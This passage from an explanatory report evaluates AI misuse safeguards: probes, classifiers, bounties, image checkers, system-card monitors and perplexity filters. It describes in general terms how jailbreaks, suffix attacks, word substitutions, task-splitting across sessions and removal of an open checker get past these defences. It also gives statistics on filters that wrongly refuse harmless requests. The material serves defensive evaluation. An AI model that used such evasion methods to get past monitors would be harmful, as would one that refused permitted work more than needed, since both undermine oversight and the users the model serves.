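where the sum runs over all positions s in the response and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. The researchers set τ to 1. If three positions have averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last receives more than 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the introduction a low score without much penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless response. The averaging also prevents one misleading token from triggering an alarm.

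The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe paired with a classifier did better than two separate language-model classifiers. The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

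Anthropic also says in its announcement of the system that internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. In experiments by Bailey and colleagues, however, even attackers limited to typed text weakened every probe, which is reason for caution.

The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The first row shows Anthropic's newer build of the 2025 design.

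| Design | Red-teaming attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Live traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

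The saving in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, but the newer build of the old design had already reached 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes other than judging prompt and response together, such as different thresholds.

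The evidence on security is weaker than it looks from the rates, because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious jailbreaks, and chance alone would give one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the three newer designs makes the case for the exchange classifier stronger, because they had eight serious jailbreaks in total and the first design's rate would have given 18 or 19. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed the protected model between tests, and for some tests the questions and payments as well.

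### What a bounty can and cannot prove

A bounty in which nobody succeeds shows only that a particular group, with particular incentives, did not find a weakness in the time available. Participants spent 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. If they discovered such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the statistical rule applied earlier to Pratap and colleagues' audit would put that rate below about one per 580 hours. A small team could work 580 hours in a few weeks.

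The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because attackers learn from their failures, share what they learn and build tools. Nobody beat the public demo in the first five days, but four entrants did in the next two. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe, but expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. These testers presumably had skills or resources that the bounty participants lacked.

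Anthropic reports that US and UK government testers found a universal jailbreak against its early classifiers, which led the company to redesign them instead of patching the single flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. That comparison measures effort, and a bounty is more useful for estimating effort than for establishing whether a system is secure. In a later test, AISI got past Constitutional Classifiers with an automated method.

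The result also depends on what red-teamers are asked to find. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the first bounty for concentrating on universal jailbreaks, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argued for this focus on the grounds that an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of detailed answers to all ten.

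This calculation's assumptions favour the defender. A real attacker can try several jailbreaks on the same step and look up some of the missing information elsewhere. The ten questions also varied in difficulty: more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest and four on the hardest. An attacker with some expertise may need help with only one or two steps, in which case a narrow jailbreak is enough.

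Anthropic has since proposed a broader measure for jailbreaks that help with hacking. In its 2026 account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic grades severity by how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. A universal jailbreak still scores highly, but a narrow one can count as serious if its output is dangerous enough.

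The way organisers judge answers can also distort a bounty's results. In the first programme, the best reports often relied on rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or on very long answers that happened to include many of the expected details. The researchers think many of these answers would have helped a real attacker much less than their scores implied. If so, some of the counted successes overstate the danger. The grader could also understate the danger by missing useful information that wasn't on its checklist.

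### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Image generators have had output-side classifiers since at least 2022. Stable Diffusion came with the safety checker mentioned earlier, which compares the finished picture's embedding with those of 17 unsafe concepts. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. The checker also compares the picture with three concepts relating to children, and a match makes the other thresholds slightly stricter.

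The developers published the checker's stored numbers without the words they represented. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the words and found that all 17 concepts were sexual. The checker can catch only the concepts on its list, however the prompt is worded. Since the list did not include violence or gore, a plainly worded request for a bloody scene could pass as easily as an optimized prompt.

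The second gap is that the checker uses one embedding for the whole picture, so a crowded scene can dilute a forbidden detail, as a long prompt can dilute a few harmful words. The third is that Stable Diffusion is open, so anyone who runs it on their own computer can remove the checker. The checker therefore protects only services that run the generator for their users.

Wang and colleagues' adaptive test of AEIOU, their prompt filter, suggests that newer image classifiers can be fairly accurate for sexual content. In each set of 100 attempts, the classifier's count of forbidden pictures was within four of the human judges' count, though the two might still have disagreed about individual pictures.

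The InGuard experiments also offer indirect evidence on false alarms. The outer system disturbed 9% to 11% of harmless requests, while its prompt classifier alone flagged 8.0%. This suggests that the picture checker added at most a few percentage points of false alarms, but the estimate is rough because the two figures were calculated differently.

### Harm in text and in pictures

For nudity and gore, a picture is easier to judge than a text because the picture itself is the forbidden material. Disguising it well enough to fool a careful viewer usually removes what the user wanted. Instructions, however, remain useful when encoded, as long as the user can decode them. A user could try something similar with pictures, for example by generating harmless parts and combining them in an editing program, but this takes extra work and the generator has supplied only the parts.

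Images are also easier than text to block before the user sees them, because a provider normally delivers an image all at once and can check it first. A chatbot that held back its whole response for checking could not show text immediately, as users expect.

The harm in a text often depends on facts outside it, such as who is asking and whether they have permission. For computer security, Anthropic therefore deliberately blocks some harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous requests.

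A text can become more or less dangerous without any change in its wording. Anthropic gives the example of a model that identifies Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before the flaw was known, a jailbreak that revealed it would have been very serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new. A classifier trained on the text alone could not tell the two cases apart.

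Classifiers have the same problem with some harmful pictures. A realistic picture of a politician taking a bribe may contain nothing that a checker for nudity or violence would flag. The harm depends on whether the event happened and whether people will believe the picture is a real photograph. An intimate picture of an adult may be acceptable on one service and a serious abuse on another if it shows a real person who did not consent. A classifier might recognise a famous face, but it can't determine from the image whether the person consented.

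## What deployed systems and official guidance show

Companies often release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. Several of OpenAI's 2026 system cards describe the filters around its products and how often they catch harmful material. These filters classify requests by meaning or check the model's output, and the cards do not mention measuring perplexity. The Australian government, however, recommends perplexity checks, and NVIDIA offers them in a software toolkit.

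### OpenAI's image filters

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks at three points. Safety classifiers screen the request before it reaches the image generator. A separate model that can reason about text and pictures then checks everything sent to the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI similarly described checks on prompts, video frames and audio transcripts for its video generator, Sora 2.

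OpenAI tested the image filters with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times and found that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 each layer would have caught. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where the system reasons and can search the web before drawing, and ran the prompts more than once to collect enough forbidden pictures.

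| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

The image layer did better in both modes, but each layer caught many of the forbidden pictures that the other missed. In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 that the image layer missed. The other 27 got past both layers, not far from the 20 or so expected if the layers' mistakes had been unrelated. In thinking mode, 58 got past both, compared with an expected 56.

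In thinking mode, the filters missed three times as large a share of the forbidden pictures as in the other mode, but in both modes just under 1% of all attempts ended with an undetected forbidden picture. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the filters had fewer forbidden pictures to catch. The prompts that still produced forbidden pictures were probably those whose harm was hardest to recognise, which would explain why the prompt layer caught fewer than half.

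The card does not give a false positive rate, which is a serious omission because a prompt filter that blocked every request would have caught all 685 forbidden pictures.

OpenAI (2025) measured both forbidden output and wrongful refusals when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. The test used thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system scored 95.5% for avoiding forbidden output and 94.1% for not refusing permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the first score rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. Forbidden output fell by about a third, while wrongful refusals more than doubled. Ordinary users would probably get fewer wrongful refusals, since these testers were deliberately testing the limits of the rules.

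OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports only the combined result. Of the prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 1.09% succeeded with one new model and 1.41% with the other. The older system, ChatGPT Images 2.0, let through 1.64% in the same test, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It had let through about 0.9% in OpenAI's April test. Its rate nearly doubled most likely because the two tests used different prompts.

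The results also varied by subject. For sexual content, the filters around the first of the new models blocked 89.1% of the prompts, and 0.52% led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. For requests related to wrongdoing, the filters blocked 10.2%, and 2.86% got through. Excluding prompts that the model answered with a safe picture, the filters stopped more than 99% of the sexual cases but only 78% of the wrongdoing cases. The 78% is imprecise because the percentages fit a test of about 245 prompts, seven of which got through. The difference is still plausible, since nudity is visible in a picture and wrongdoing often depends on facts the picture doesn't show.

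This was a fixed test, so the card provides no evidence about adaptive attackers.

### Monitors around language models

In its July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a monitor for dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on one of these subjects. If it does, a second model checks whether the content falls into a forbidden category, and can block the response. The two larger models, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that use the model's activations, like the probes described earlier. These can pause a response partway through while another check determines whether it is harmful.

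The table gives the share of harmful test cases that the monitor caught.

| Subject | Prompt | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Hacking | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts every case caught from either the prompt or the response, checking prompts added 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in hacking. If the two checks had made mistakes independently, the overall figures would have been about 99% in biology and 95% in hacking. The two checks for hacking therefore seem to miss mostly the same cases, unlike the two layers around the image generator, possibly because the harm often depends on whether the user has permission to test a system, which can't be determined from the prompt or the response.

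OpenAI built the test from borderline cases in real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples. The detection rates therefore apply only to kinds of misuse that the company already knew about or had imagined. OpenAI's account of the monitor omits the false positive rate and the share of traffic that reaches the second model. Anthropic published both figures for Constitutional Classifiers++.

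OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the model's normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes.

That zero applies to one attack that OpenAI had already found and fixed. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours, and expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy, the second model's reasoning and immediate feedback on how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Their speed is therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need, but their findings show that working jailbreaks remained.

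OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same misuse monitor used with a newer model, which OpenAI had trained to resist jailbreaks better. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the model with its safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused or blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the filters' blocks with the model's own refusals, so the filters may have had little to do with the change.

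Before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that did not seem directly related to computer security.

A later test did examine the model separately from its filters. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, tested an early version of OpenAI's next flagship model with the external biology classifiers turned off. The model rarely refused one set of harmful requests, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request in the set even without the classifiers. Testing only the complete system would have missed the original problem because the filters compensated for it.

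Anthropic's disclosures focus more on how often its filters interrupt users. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Flagged queries went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users whose harmless requests were flagged could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

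This is not directly comparable to the 0.05% of traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20, and each request had an independent 0.26% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 5% of sessions would be affected. Fable 5's safeguards also cover more subjects, and some of the triggers were presumably correct.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false positives in biology so that it could release the model for other uses. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model.

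Such comparisons can quickly become outdated. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, seconds0's outside test using academic questions, notes that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model.

Comparable rates for the filters on Google's and Microsoft's live services are hard to find. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published detailed results for their probes, but these come from test sets and do not measure how often Gemini's users are blocked.

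### Official advice to measure perplexity

The Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for the Australian government's Information Security Manual, explicitly recommends checking prompts for unnatural text. In control ISM-1924, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *ISM-1924*, it originally advised anyone building an application on a language model to measure the perplexity of the sentences that users type, so as to catch hostile strings added to a request, such as those from a GCG search, and limit their effect. In September 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) extended the control to all generative AI applications and reworded its aim as preventing unintended behaviour.

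The control suits the attack it names, and scoring sentences separately should reduce dilution. But it does not specify a threshold or a scoring model, so two organisations could follow it with filters that behave very differently. Following it also provides no assurance against suffixes that an attacker has made fluent.

The 2025 change also extended the control to image generators. Perplexity is less reliable for prompts written as lists of fragments, so a developer who applied a threshold chosen for chatbot prompts to an image generator could block many ordinary users.

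ISM-1924 is part of a manual that changes several times a year. In December 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) withdrew a neighbouring control based on the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security risks for language-model applications, and added a new one on AI. Cybernion (2026), a security company, reports that the June 2026 edition added four more AI controls. One of them disables direct access to external public data for AI applications that process classified information. This restriction limits the damage an attack can do even if no filter detects the malicious prompt.

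NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to language-model applications, offers two simple tests based on perplexity. One scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately and flags the prompt if either is too improbable. Like ISM-1924, this test targets machine-made strings attached to a request.

The other test divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high scores. A prompt of 3,000 characters with a perplexity of 30 scores 100, while a prompt of 300 characters with the same perplexity scores 10. The test therefore flags long, fluent prompts, the reverse of what an unnaturalness filter does. Many handwritten jailbreaks are long because they set up a character or a story, so the test may catch some that an ordinary perplexity filter would miss. But it doesn't measure what the text asks for, so pasting in a long, well-written report could trigger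 it just as easily.

### Attacks on live systems

The attacks reported from live systems look different from the suffixes that ISM-1924 describes. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* summarises a BBC report on ChatGPT's image generator. Researchers slightly changed a prompt meant to produce humorous pictures and got graphic violence and sexualised images, though the altered prompts did not explicitly ask for either.

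A perplexity filter would probably not have flagged such prompts, and a meaning-based filter would have found little to detect in their wording. The finished pictures should have been easier to recognise, so the report is also evidence against the output check. It does not show how often that check fails, because it describes successful attempts without giving the number of unsuccessful ones.

Other evidence also suggests that jailbreaks are often readable. Most of the public jailbreaks in Pratap and colleagues' audit were fluent role-plays and scenarios, and some of the methods that beat Anthropic's public demo relied on word substitutions, which can read naturally.

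This evidence doesn't establish what share of real attacks are garbled. Pratap and colleagues looked specifically for fluent jailbreaks. People tend to post prompts that work and are easy to adapt, so public collections overrepresent such prompts. The demo's volunteers were also not typical users.

Fluent attacks are probably more common among ordinary users, because anyone can write a story, while a GCG search takes technical skill and computing time. But someone without those resources can copy a finished string, and some strings work on several models. Professional attackers may also use automated searches. OpenAI included such searches in its tests of GPT-5.6, though its account does not describe how natural the resulting prompts looked.

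In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes attackers who divide a harmful task into permitted steps across sessions, accounts and tools. This kind of misuse does not depend on the style of any one prompt, so the company also looks for patterns in an account's behaviour, much as Glukhov and colleagues recommended, and can restrict or ban users.

A provider's logs would be the most direct evidence of what users try, but a log of flagged prompts mostly reflects what the filter can catch. Suppose a service receives 900 fluent jailbreaks and 100 garbled ones, and its perplexity filter catches 95 of the garbled ones and none of the fluent ones. Every attack in the log would be garbled, and the provider might conclude that it had chosen the right filter. A guard model trained on role-play could instead produce a log of mostly fluent attacks, making garbled ones seem rare.

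Providers also have a security reason to withhold some information. OpenAI says its published account of the safeguards summarizes an internal report that contains information useful to attackers. But an attacker would learn very little from a false positive rate for a whole product, and customers need that rate to weigh the protection against the harmless requests it wrongly flags.

To estimate how many attacks its filters miss, a provider could have people review a random sample of conversations that no filter flagged. But if only one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contained a successful jailbreak, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.
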